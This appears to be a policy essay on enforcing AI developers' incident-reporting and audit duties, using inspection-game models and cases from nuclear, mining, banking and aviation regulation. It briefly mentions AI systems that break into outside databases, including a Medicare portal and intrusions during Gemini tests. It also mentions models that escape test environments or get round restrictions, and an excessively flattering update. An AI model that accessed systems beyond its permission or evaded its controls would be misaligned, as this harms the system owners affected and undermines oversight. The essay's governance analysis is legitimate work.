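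*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. Its influence is weak evidence that it works, and regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. On his website page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists studies that he considers evidence of its effectiveness, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but he is one of the theory's inventors.

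One objection to an enforcement pyramid is that a developer that expects only a warning for its first breach can launch one model without an audit, keep the profit and comply afterwards. Gradual escalation also makes little sense when the first breach could be catastrophic. If a developer has hidden evidence that its model helps people make biological weapons, the regulator can't begin by explaining why reporting matters. The regulator can reduce both problems by choosing its first response according to the danger and the likely profit, and by starting with persuasion only for minor faults.

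The pyramid also does nothing about breaches the regulator never discovers. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, note that researchers have studied extensively how inspectors, after arriving on site, negotiate with firms. If a developer conceals an incident, inspectors may never have a reason to visit.

A harsh sanction at the top may not make persuasion easier. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research in which non-violent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and was less effective when a violent group fought alongside it. The article concludes that responsive regulatory theory fails as a general account of how to influence people. Armed struggle is very different from revoking a company's licence, so this research is a reason to test in each setting whether a harsh sanction helps persuasion,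 not evidence against licence sanctions.

### Closer inspection for past offenders

The economist Winston Harrington gave a more mathematical argument for escalation in 1988. He wanted to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. Friesen (2001) describes Harrington's model in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. The regulator sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the ordinary group face few inspections and low fines. A firm that fails an inspection moves to a target group with more inspections and higher fines, and can return only after passing an inspection.

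Suppose compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and the law caps fines at $12 million. If the regulator inspected each firm with a probability of one half, the expected fine would be at most $6 million and the firm would never comply.

Now suppose the regulator uses two groups. Each year it inspects a fifth of the ordinary group, fines nobody there, and moves violators to the target group. It inspects half of the target group each year and fines violators $12 million. If the firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, violating forever in the target group costs it $60 million in today's money. Complying until an inspection returns it to the ordinary group, violating there until an inspector catches it, and repeating the cycle costs about $38 million. The firm therefore complies while in the target group, even though a year's compliance costs more than a year's expected fine.

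Let c be the annual cost of complying, F the fine in the target group, p₁ and p₂ the chances of inspection in the ordinary and target groups, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. With no fines in the ordinary group and certain release after a successful inspection, a firm in the target group complies when

c < p₂F + δp₂ × p₂F / (1 − δ(1 − p₁)).

The first term is the expected fine the firm avoids this year, and the second is the value of a chance to escape later fines. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is $15.6 million, so the firm would comply even if compliance cost 50% more.

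The firm in this example complies only about 29 per cent of the time, because it goes back to violating whenever it returns to the ordinary group. Friesen shows that a target group gives no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, since a firm that always complies never has to fear being moved there. An AI regulator would want to hear about every loss of control over a model, so the penalty for a first concealment would have to be enough by itself to deter it. Closer inspection of past offenders would better suit routine duties, such as sending quarterly risk summaries, where an occasional lapse does less harm.

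Harrington also assumed that all firms were alike and that the regulator knew their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that his results may not hold without these assumptions. An AI regulator would have only a vague idea of how much the delay caused by an audit costs each developer. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory by moving participants between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and they attributed this to people's limited ability to calculate the best strategy.

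*Regulatory dealing* suggests that firms may also have obeyed despite low fines because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerated breaches in some areas to obtain better compliance in others.

### Evidence from air pollution

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from the EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act. The agency can name a plant a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines until the plant deals with its violations. A Texas oil refinery received this status after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals in 2011. When it had another small release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and left the category in 2013.

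Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated how much this treatment of repeat offenders achieves in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. They used records of inspections, fines, violations and investments from 2007 to 2013 for nearly all industrial plants in heavily polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million observations, one per plant per quarter.

In their 2018 working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modelled a plant that decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control, given how regulators usually treat plants with its record. They then estimated the burdens of investment, inspections, fines and priority status that best explained what the plants had done. On average, priority status was as burdensome as a $10,900 fine every quarter, on top of actual fines, perhaps because it harmed a plant's reputation with its neighbours. An investment was as burdensome as a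 $480,000 fine.

They used these estimates to simulate what plants would do if fines did not rise for high priority violators. Pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if regulators kept total fines the same. To keep damage the same, regulators would have to collect more than six times as much in fines. The working paper also found that raising fines even more steeply for high priority violators would have little effect, so most of the benefit apparently came from fining these violators more at all.

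These results come from simulations, because the EPA never abolished escalating penalties. The simulations also assume that the regulator would behave as it did in the past, although officials might inspect differently under different rules. The larger difference for AI is that the study concerns chimney emissions, which inspectors can measure. It therefore supports escalating penalties for breaches that a regulator can find, but is less helpful for concealed incidents.

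### A simulated AI regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a regulator can take increasingly severe action against AI developers. Six fictional developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product over 40 monthly rounds, and customers, investors and the press react to the developers' test scores and accidents. Language models make the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, while in others these actors follow fixed rules.

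The regulator can seek a voluntary commitment, publish advice, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a sanction. It can also open an emergency investigation after a critical incident. An audit lowers the developer's research efficiency by 15 per cent for three months, and a sanction also reduces its outside funding by 10 per cent. Audits are advisory and cannot stop a release.

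In one simulation run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator commissioned an audit five months later, so customers punished the developer long before the regulator did. The developer's share had recovered to about 68 per cent by the end of the run. But this was a single run, and the simulation's fixed rules determine how customers respond to an incident.

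The simulation does not show whether stronger interventions deter misconduct, because Dave and colleagues used the same regulator settings in every run they reported. In the runs with fixed rules, each recent intervention makes a developer move two percentage points of its budget from research to safety, up to a maximum of six. The researchers wrote that response into the program, so it is not a finding. The simulation also leaves out the main difficulty with a reporting duty, which is that developers may conceal incidents. In the simulation, news of an incident always reaches customers, investors and the regulator in the same round.

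Dave and colleagues found that secret test questions brought benchmark scores closer to customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks when language models made the decisions in their simulation. They say the simulation produces hypotheses and does not predict any real market. They also outline a future experiment in which a developer promises to spend a certain amount on safety, and the regulator later checks whether it kept the promise and penalises it if it did not. That experiment would be more relevant to audits, particularly if developers could falsify what the regulator sees.

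### The mine-safety power that went unused

Even a moderate sanction is useless if officials never impose it. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) could declare that a mine had a "pattern of violations". If an inspector then found another serious violation within 90 days, the operator had to withdraw workers from the affected area until the problem was fixed. This sanction was partial and had a clear condition for ending it, much like the ones that seem promising for AI.

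The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that MSHA took nearly 13 years to write rules for the pattern-of-violations category, while mining companies and unions argued over them. For about 17 years after that, its district offices each interpreted the rules differently and placed no mines in the category. MSHA introduced a computerised scoring system in 2007 and issued its first and only notice in 2008. It did not enforce the notice because an independent review commission had changed some of the citations supporting it.

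MSHA had made the power harder to use than Congress intended. Safety+Health's *MSHA’s pattern-of-violations program not working* explains that the agency's own rules required companies to exhaust their appeals before the agency could act. A mine could therefore delay the sanction by contesting its citations. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, Massey Energy did this at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia.

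On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. MSHA then discovered that a computer error had left the mine off its latest list of potential offenders. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found logic errors in the computer program and reported that MSHA had not monitored whether mines carried out their improvement plans. At a U.S. Senate hearing about a year after the disaster, one speaker blamed the failure largely on obstacles MSHA had created over decades.

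The Center for Progressive Reform argues that a sound rule, properly applied, might have prevented the explosion. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether Massey would have made the mine safe or merely corrected the faults that inspectors cited. We also can't learn from this case whether the sanction would have deterred other companies, since none of them had reason to expect it. The case does show that the follow-through probability can be close to zero even when the sanction is limited and temporary.

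In 2013 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) removed the requirement to wait for final decisions on appeals before counting violations. An AI law could likewise let the regulator count a reporting violation while the developer contests it, and set a deadline for deciding whether several violations justify a suspension. This would make the threat of suspension more credible, but it would increase the risk that a developer loses sales over a violation that a court later rejects. A quick hearing before the suspension begins would reduce that risk.

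### Limits on growth at Wells Fargo and Boeing

Regulators have been more willing to stop a large company from growing than to close it. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the Federal Reserve required better governance and risk controls before the bank could expand. Customers kept their accounts, and the branches stayed open.

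Wells Fargo initially expected the Federal Reserve's cap on its assets to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. The cost probably grew as its competitors expanded. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's stayed just below the cap. The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap in April 2020 to let the bank lend more to small businesses during the pandemic, and removed it in June 2025.

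Officials had worried in 2012 that even a hearing on HSBC's American charter could cause a financial crisis. The Wells Fargo cap shows that a regulator can impose a serious restriction on one of the largest American banks, and keep it in place for more than seven years, without causing such a crisis. The cap's effect on conduct is harder to judge. Wells Fargo also paid billions of dollars in penalties and changed its chief executive, so the cap was only one reason to reform. It may have lasted so long because the reforms were difficult, or because delay cost the bank too little to make it hurry. Nobody can count the frauds that other banks avoided because they feared a similar cap.

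The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted Boeing's growth in much the same way. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Later that month, the FAA refused to allow any increase in 737 MAX production, which held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Airlines could keep flying their existing aircraft once they passed inspection, and Boeing could keep delivering new ones.

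For much of 2024, however, Boeing built far fewer than 38 aircraft a month because of quality problems and then a strike. The cap cost it little during those months, since lifting it would not have increased production. Boeing also faced pressure from airlines, extra FAA inspections and a change of chief executive, so later improvements in quality are weak evidence of what the cap achieved. The case is better evidence that a regulator can impose such a limit, even on a company with only one large competitor.

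### The special manager at Crown Melbourne

Crown Melbourne runs a large casino in the Australian state of Victoria. In October 2021 a royal commission found the company unfit to hold its licence, after hearing evidence of money laundering, unpaid tax and poor treatment of problem gamblers. The commission advised against cancelling the licence immediately because doing so would harm workers, suppliers and the state's economy. The casino stayed open under a special manager, who for two years could inspect its records and direct its operations. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown was fit to keep its licence.

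Under the arrangement, Crown would lose its licence by default after the two years unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that the company had become fit to hold it. Officials who usually avoid revocation by postponing a decision could not do so here. They could still avoid it by judging the company's progress generously, so the rule made the threat more credible without making revocation certain.

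The special manager made it possible to declare a major employer unfit without closing it. Crown's recovery cannot be confidently attributed to the manager or the threat to its licence, because the private equity firm Blackstone bought the company in 2022 and regulators imposed large fines during the same period. Other casino owners may also have drawn the less helpful lesson that a sufficiently important casino will stay open even if it is found unfit.

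### Partial sanctions for AI developers

An AI regulator could adapt these measures to different breaches of reporting and audit duties. The table leaves out full revocation, which the regulator could still use against developers that kept concealing incidents after lesser sanctions.

| Sanction | Breach it would fit best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend one model or feature | An unreported incident that points to a continuing danger in that model or feature | Customers may have built their software around it |
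| Bar new releases | A skipped or late audit | Existing models stay available, even if they are dangerous |
| Cap computing use | Repeated violations caused by weak internal controls | Hard to check, and cheap for a company that isn't growing |
| Appoint a monitor | Misleading an auditor, or withholding or deleting records | Depends on the monitor's skill and independence |

Suspending a single model would resemble the European Commission's power to restrict one. The regulator could also suspend only some of a model's capabilities. If a model had attacked outside computers while working as an agent, the regulator could suspend its ability to run programs and let customers keep using it to draft and translate text. The order would have to describe the dangerous capability rather than name the product, because the developer could otherwise offer the same feature under another name.

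A licence law could also make refusal to cooperate a ground for suspension. Under the Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, gambling companies in Great Britain can have their licences suspended if they fail to cooperate with a review. The Commission says it contacts the company first and suspends a licence only when it reasonably believes that nothing else would deal with the alleged breaches while it investigates. An AI regulator could similarly give a developer a few days to produce missing logs before suspending its licence, and end the suspension when the developer handed them over.

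A ban on new releases suits a skipped audit because it takes back the time the developer gained. Suppose skipping an audit saves three weeks, and a week of delay costs the developer as much as a week's head start is worth. To outweigh the expected gain, the ban must last longer than 3/(D × S) weeks, where D is the chance that the regulator finds the breach and S is the chance that it then imposes the ban. If D is 50% and S is 90%, that is about seven weeks. The regulator doesn't need to know the dollar value of a week, because it cancels out. In a close race, however, a week of delay may not offset a week's head start, since a few weeks' lead at the right moment could be worth more than seven weeks later on. The ban would also need to cover new internal uses of the model, or the developer could keep using it to build the next one.

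A computing cap would copy the limits on Wells Fargo and Boeing. A cap set at a developer's current level would soon constrain a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026, but it might barely affect one with spare chips and few new customers. If the cap covered all computing, the developer could ration customers' access to protect its research. A separate cap on training would prevent that, but the regulator would have to check what each group of chips was used for. More efficient software would gradually weaken either cap, so the regulator would need to review the limit regularly.

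A monitor is most useful against dishonesty because it also makes detection more likely. In the example at the start of this section, a $300 million suspension had an expected cost of $75 million. If a monitor with access to the developer's logs and meetings raised the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent, the same suspension would have an expected cost of $135 million. The developer could still hide things from the monitor, but would have to involve more people and take more risks. As at Crown, the law could end the licence after a fixed period unless the regulator was satisfied with the developer's progress.

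### Plans to move customers

Some breaches may still require the regulator to take a widely used model offline. It could prepare by requiring a continuity plan as a condition of the licence. The plan would identify customers who could not tolerate an interruption, name a substitute model for each important use, and explain how customers could transfer their data and how long this would take. Large American banks already have to file plans for how their failure could be handled in an orderly way.

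A hospital could test a second model in its records system before any suspension, rather than spend months doing so afterwards. If rival developers had the capacity to serve a suspended developer's customers, moving those customers quickly would reduce the harm the sanction does to the public and so make the regulator more willing to impose it.

The developer has a reason to write a poor plan, because its licence is safer when its customers find it harder to leave. The regulator should therefore test the plan, perhaps by requiring some customers to run on the substitute model for a day each year. This would cost money and annoy customers. The requirement would make most sense for hospitals, power companies and other users whose work could not stop. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would not need a plan.

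The regulator could also exempt essential customers from a suspension, although each exemption reduces the developer's loss. If exempt customers accounted for a fifth of the $300 million, the loss would fall to $240 million. With the same 50% chance of detection and 50% chance of suspension, the expected loss would be $60 million, still more than the $50 million saved by skipping the audit. If exempt customers accounted for a third, the expected loss would equal the $50 million saved, and the suspension would no longer deter the developer unless the exemptions also made the regulator more willing to impose it.

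## How breaches are detected

A regulator can act only on breaches it knows about, so even a well-designed suspension deters nobody if D, the detection probability, is close to zero. D varies widely between duties. The regulator will notice if a developer's annual audit report doesn't arrive. If the auditor saw only half of the logs, the report may look much like an honest one. And if a model escapes from its test environment and the developer keeps quiet, the regulator doesn't know that a report was due.

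### The inspection game

The compliance condition treats D as a given number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, warned that this is a mistake when the number depends on someone else's decisions. Leaving umbrellas at home doesn't make rain more likely, but police patrol more when drivers speed. Tsebelis called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone.

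His main example was a game between drivers and the police. Drivers prefer to speed only when no police are about, and the police, to save effort, prefer to patrol only when drivers are speeding. He applied the same reasoning to regulated industries.

Suppose an AI developer would save $50 million by concealing an incident. An inspection costs $15 million and always uncovers a concealed incident in time to prevent any harm. Without an inspection, the concealed incident costs the public $300 million. When the regulator finds a concealed incident, it suspends a model half the time. A suspension costs the developer $300 million, so an inspection costs a developer that has concealed an incident $150 million on average. The example leaves out the harm a suspension does to customers.

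| | The regulator inspects | The regulator does not inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer reports | Developer: no change. Public: loses $15 million | No change for either |
| The developer conceals | Developer: loses $100 million. Public: loses $15 million | Developer: gains $50 million. Public: loses $300 million |

In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the regulator decides at random whether to inspect and the developer decides at random whether to report or conceal. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always report, so the regulator would stop inspecting to save money. The developer would then start concealing, and the regulator would have to start inspecting again.

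Let q be the probability that the regulator inspects and p the probability that the developer conceals. Concealing earns the developer 50 − 150q million dollars on average, and reporting earns it nothing. It is willing to do either only when the two are equally good:

50 − 150q = 0, so q = 1/3.

The regulator spends $15 million if it inspects. If it doesn't, the public loses 300p million dollars on average. The regulator is willing to do either only when these amounts are equal:

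15 = 300p, so p = 0.05.

The regulator therefore inspects a third of the time, and the developer conceals one incident in twenty. In general,

q = G/(S × L) and p = k/h,

where k is the cost of an inspection and h is the harm it prevents when there is something to find.

If the legislature doubled the developer's loss from a suspension, L, to $600 million, the inspection rate would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. The developer would still conceal one incident in twenty, because L does not appear in the formula for the concealment rate, p. At first, developers would report more to avoid the heavier penalty. The regulator would then find fewer concealed incidents and cut its inspections until developers concealed as often as before. The public's average loss would stay at $15 million, because the cost of inspections would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million while losses from undiscovered incidents would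 rise from $10 million to $12.5 million.

Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer breaches should change the inspectors' costs and rewards. If better access to a developer's logs reduced the cost of an inspection from $15 million to $3 million, the developer would conceal only one incident in a hundred.

### When a heavier penalty still works

The result that higher penalties don't reduce concealment applies only if the expected penalty already exceeds the gain. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not stop a developer from concealing an incident to save $50 million, even with daily inspections. In this example, raising the average penalty from $1 million to just over $50 million would cut concealment from every incident to one in twenty.

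It also assumes that the regulator can cut its inspections when firms behave well. If a law instead fixed the inspection rate at 34 per cent, a developer would lose $1 million on average by concealing an incident, so it would always report. Inspections would cost $5.1 million per case, and no incidents would go undiscovered. If the legislature then doubled the loss from a suspension, a rate of 17 per cent would be enough. A heavier penalty therefore helps a regulator that can commit to an inspection rate, because it can get the same compliance with fewer inspections.

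Tsebelis thought his result would hold even if the police set their patrol rate first and drivers responded. But in his argument the police cut the rate again once drivers start to obey, which a binding commitment would prevent. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) likewise found that his claim about penalties holds in some cases but not others.

Legislators can commit a regulator to regular inspections. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, note that federal law required the FDA to inspect every registered drug factory at least once every two years. Such a rule can be hard to defend in a budget debate, though, because inspectors find almost no violations when it works.

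Inspectors may also miss concealed incidents. If each inspection uncovered only half of them, the developer in the example would conceal one incident in ten instead of one in twenty, and the regulator would have to inspect two thirds of the time.

Tsebelis supported his theory with a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since poor data can hide a real effect. He also accepted that a heavier penalty may reduce breaches in the short run. The short run could matter most for AI, because a regulator's budget may take a year or two to adjust, and developers will have released new models by then.

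### The close monitoring of nuclear power

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, within an hour of declaring an emergency. The operator has four or eight hours to report many lesser events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, and usually 60 days to submit a full written report.

The NRC also stations its own inspectors at the plants. According to Lochbaum's *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (2014), a trial of these resident inspectors began in 1974 and the NRC formally adopted the scheme in 1977. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC extended it to every plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Walking the Beat With a Nuclear Patrolman* counted 181 on-site inspectors at 110 plants in 1996 and described them walking the corridors, reading the control-room instruments and questioning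 the operators.

Even so, resident inspectors see little of what goes on. NRC managers estimate that inspectors examine about 5 per cent of a plant's activities each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency. The group points out that any fault an inspector finds has already got past the plant's own training, procedures, supervisors, tests and internal audits. The operator should therefore repair the fault and find out why those safeguards failed, since the same weaknesses may have let through other faults that no inspector saw.

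GAO reported in 1987 that NRC inspections had found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986. That total does not show how many violations the inspectors missed. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader tried to find out by comparing the NRC's public reports with leaked confidential reviews by an industry body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings in the industry's reviews. The NRC replied that the industry's reviewers also looked at matters unrelated to safety. Nobody could independently confirm that the leaked reviews were genuine, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

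### Estimating what inspectors miss

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used data from more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections to jointly model how often plants broke the rules and how likely inspectors were to notice.

Suppose a plant commits an average of λ violations between inspections, and the inspector notices each one with probability π. The inspector will find λ × π violations on average. Finding ten could mean that the plant committed ten and the inspector noticed them all, or that it committed twenty and the inspector missed half.

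Differences between inspectors help separate these possibilities. If one inspector finds an average of four violations at a group of plants and another finds two at very similar plants, the second is probably missing at least half. Feinstein's models also allow a missed violation to continue until the next inspection, when an inspector may find it. He used the models to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, and to study whether undetected violations were related to later "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for significant safety events.

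Feinstein found that inspectors differed substantially in how likely they were to detect violations, so the chance of detection depends partly on which inspector a plant gets. Comparing inspectors cannot reveal types of violation that all of them miss, so even a careful estimate may overstate that chance.

Macher and colleagues found similar variation at the FDA in a study of over 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 drug factories by more than 700 investigators. After allowing for differences between factories, they found that some investigators were 30 per cent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20 per cent less likely. A strict investigator doesn't necessarily notice more than a lenient one, so these figures mix detection with severity. However, they also found that training and experience affected the results, which suggests that an agency can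 improve detection without hiring more people.

The US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional offices differed in their findings, and that the commission's oversight relied heavily on its staff's professional judgement. An AI regulator would depend on judgement even more, because the field has fewer settled standards for competent safety testing.

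### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In the spring of 2000, a photograph taken during refuelling at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio showed rusty streams on the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*, the plant's owner assumed that water had leaked onto the lid from above, and restarted the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant and introduced a new oversight process that year, but it did not recognise the danger either.

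In 2001 workers at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors what their inspections had found, and wanted the most vulnerable reactors checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring of 2002. It gave the NRC inaccurate information that made its earlier inspections seem more thorough than they had been. Deposits of boric acid had hidden part of the lid during those inspections.

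In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. The NRC never issued it, and instead accepted the company's offer to shut down on 16 February 2002. The following month, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The company's inaccurate information lowered both D and S. It concealed the state of the lid and left NRC staff without proof of a leak, which weakened the case for the shutdown order. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown also strongly influenced the decision.

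In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy about $5.5 million, a record for the agency. The next year the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Juries convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. The reactor had stayed shut until March 2004, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million. The company would have had to pay for some of the repairs even if it had been honest, but the shutdown still cost it far more than the penalties.

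The company could delay an inspection but couldn't remove the hole, whereas an AI developer might be able to hide an incident just by deleting some logs.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful because of such differences, since it helps to show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit a known building and examine a known machine. AI inspectors can visit a data centre, but its computers look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or running a dangerous experiment.

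Outsiders can see most once a developer releases a model, because customers and researchers can then test it, compare it with the developer's claims and publish what they find. In 2025, users could see in their own conversations that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Outsiders could not have noticed the same fault in a model that only employees used.

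Developers also publish safety frameworks, test results and reports on how criminals and foreign governments misuse their products. These are valuable, but the developer chooses what goes into them. A published framework sets out what a company promised to do, and an inspector would need internal records to check whether the company did it. Misuse reports mostly cover the conduct of customers, which is less embarrassing for a developer than the conduct of its own models or staff.

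Outsiders see very little of three things that matter for reporting and audit duties:

- **Internal use.** A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all.
- **Training incidents.** A model may try to get round its restrictions while the developer is still training it.
- **Unreported tests.** A developer may run ten safety tests and publish the eight with reassuring results.

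Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, looked for companies' published procedures for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some had made narrower promises, such as Anthropic's to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its standard level. Companies may have had unpublished procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans for safety incidents, but outsiders could not hold companies to procedures they had not seen.

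The same review describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The companies have published few details about how it works. Sharing information with competitors may make the industry safer, but it raises D only if somebody also tells the regulator.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter system that borrows from nuclear power and aviation. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. If the document claimed that the model could not help a non-expert find and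 exploit software flaws, the developer would have to report even one case of it doing so, whether or not anyone was harmed.

This definition would make concealment easier to prove, because an inspector could compare the developer's records with its written claims. A cautious developer could respond by making vaguer claims, so the regulator would need to review the document before release. Ortega applies the approach only to publicly released systems, although he notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. Without that extension, the rule would not cover incidents during internal use, which outsiders are least able to see.

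### Two disclosures in September 2026

Singer and colleagues report that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Two cases from 2026 show how long the public or a government may wait to hear about these incidents.

An AI system gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Intrusions by Google's Gemini models during tests in May were not confirmed until September, at least three months later.

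These dates do not show when each developer first noticed the problem. A developer that reported an intrusion in September might have discovered it that day because its monitoring was poor, or it might have known since June and kept quiet. A regulator would need the developer's internal messages and logs to tell which had happened.

In the Medicare case, no AI law clearly required a report to the Australian government. California's SB 53 was in force, but under that Act unauthorised access is a critical safety incident only if it also involves one of the listed harms or the listed kind of dangerous deception. Even then, the report would go to California. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data that they hold, so the duty falls on whoever runs the portal, not on an outside developer whose system gets into it.

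The EU's reporting duty had applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. The duty probably did not cover access to an Australian portal, and a report to the European AI Office would not have informed Australia anyway.

The European duty is more relevant to the Gemini tests, because Google had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether Google had to report the intrusions depends on how serious they were and whether the Act covered the models being tested. SB 53 would have required a report only if the intrusions met the same narrow conditions as in the Medicare case. American computer-crime law forbids unauthorised access but does not require an intruder to report itself.

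New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, the developer would have had to report the Medicare access by 21 June, provided that the access counted as a loss of control and the developer knew of it on the day it happened.

A late report is much better than none, since it lets the victim check what the intruder saw. But in 84 days a developer could finish testing a model, release it and earn billions of dollars from it. These are also only the incidents that became known, and nobody can estimate D from them without knowing how many other incidents developers never disclosed.

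### Ways to find more breaches

A regulator can learn of a concealed incident from a member of the developer's staff, from a victim, from an evaluator who works inside the company, or through its own inspections. If these sources are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the incident is

D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…,

where each d is the chance that one source reveals it. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent for staff, 5 per cent for victims and 10 per cent for inspections. D is then about 32 per cent. With a $300 million suspension that the regulator imposes half the time, the expected loss is about $47 million, so a developer would still conceal an incident to save $50 million. An embedded evaluator with an even chance of discovering the incident would raise D to about 66 per cent and the expected loss to $99 million, and the developer would report it.

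Real sources of detection overlap, so the true figure is lower. A developer that deletes its logs hides the incident from both the evaluator and the inspector, and leaves an employee with no evidence to prove it happened.

Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that nobody outside the company could find. If each person who knows about an incident has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 per cent when five people know and 64 per cent when fifty do. A developer can therefore lower the chance of detection by telling fewer people, but this also makes the incident harder to investigate and fix.

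SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. Broader reporting duties would protect more whistleblowers. If a model breaks into a database and the developer has no duty to report it, an engineer who objects may have no violation to disclose.

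Financial rewards could encourage more people to report breaches. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which is little compensation for a researcher who expects never to work at a leading laboratory again. A suspension raises no money, so rewards under a licensing law would have to come from another source, such as licence fees.

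**Victims** are a good source of evidence when a model attacks their computers, because they have their own logs, which the developer cannot delete. But a victim may not notice the attack, or may not be able to tell that an AI system carried it out and which company ran it. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to watch the news, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public, so a victim does not have to rely on the developer to pass them on. Neither approach helps detect a skipped test or a misled auditor, because these breaches have no immediate victim.

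**Embedded evaluators** would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. They would work inside a developer's offices, with access to its internal models, test results and staff. In the inspection game, they would also let the regulator commit to inspecting, because a permanent post is harder to cut than a planned visit.

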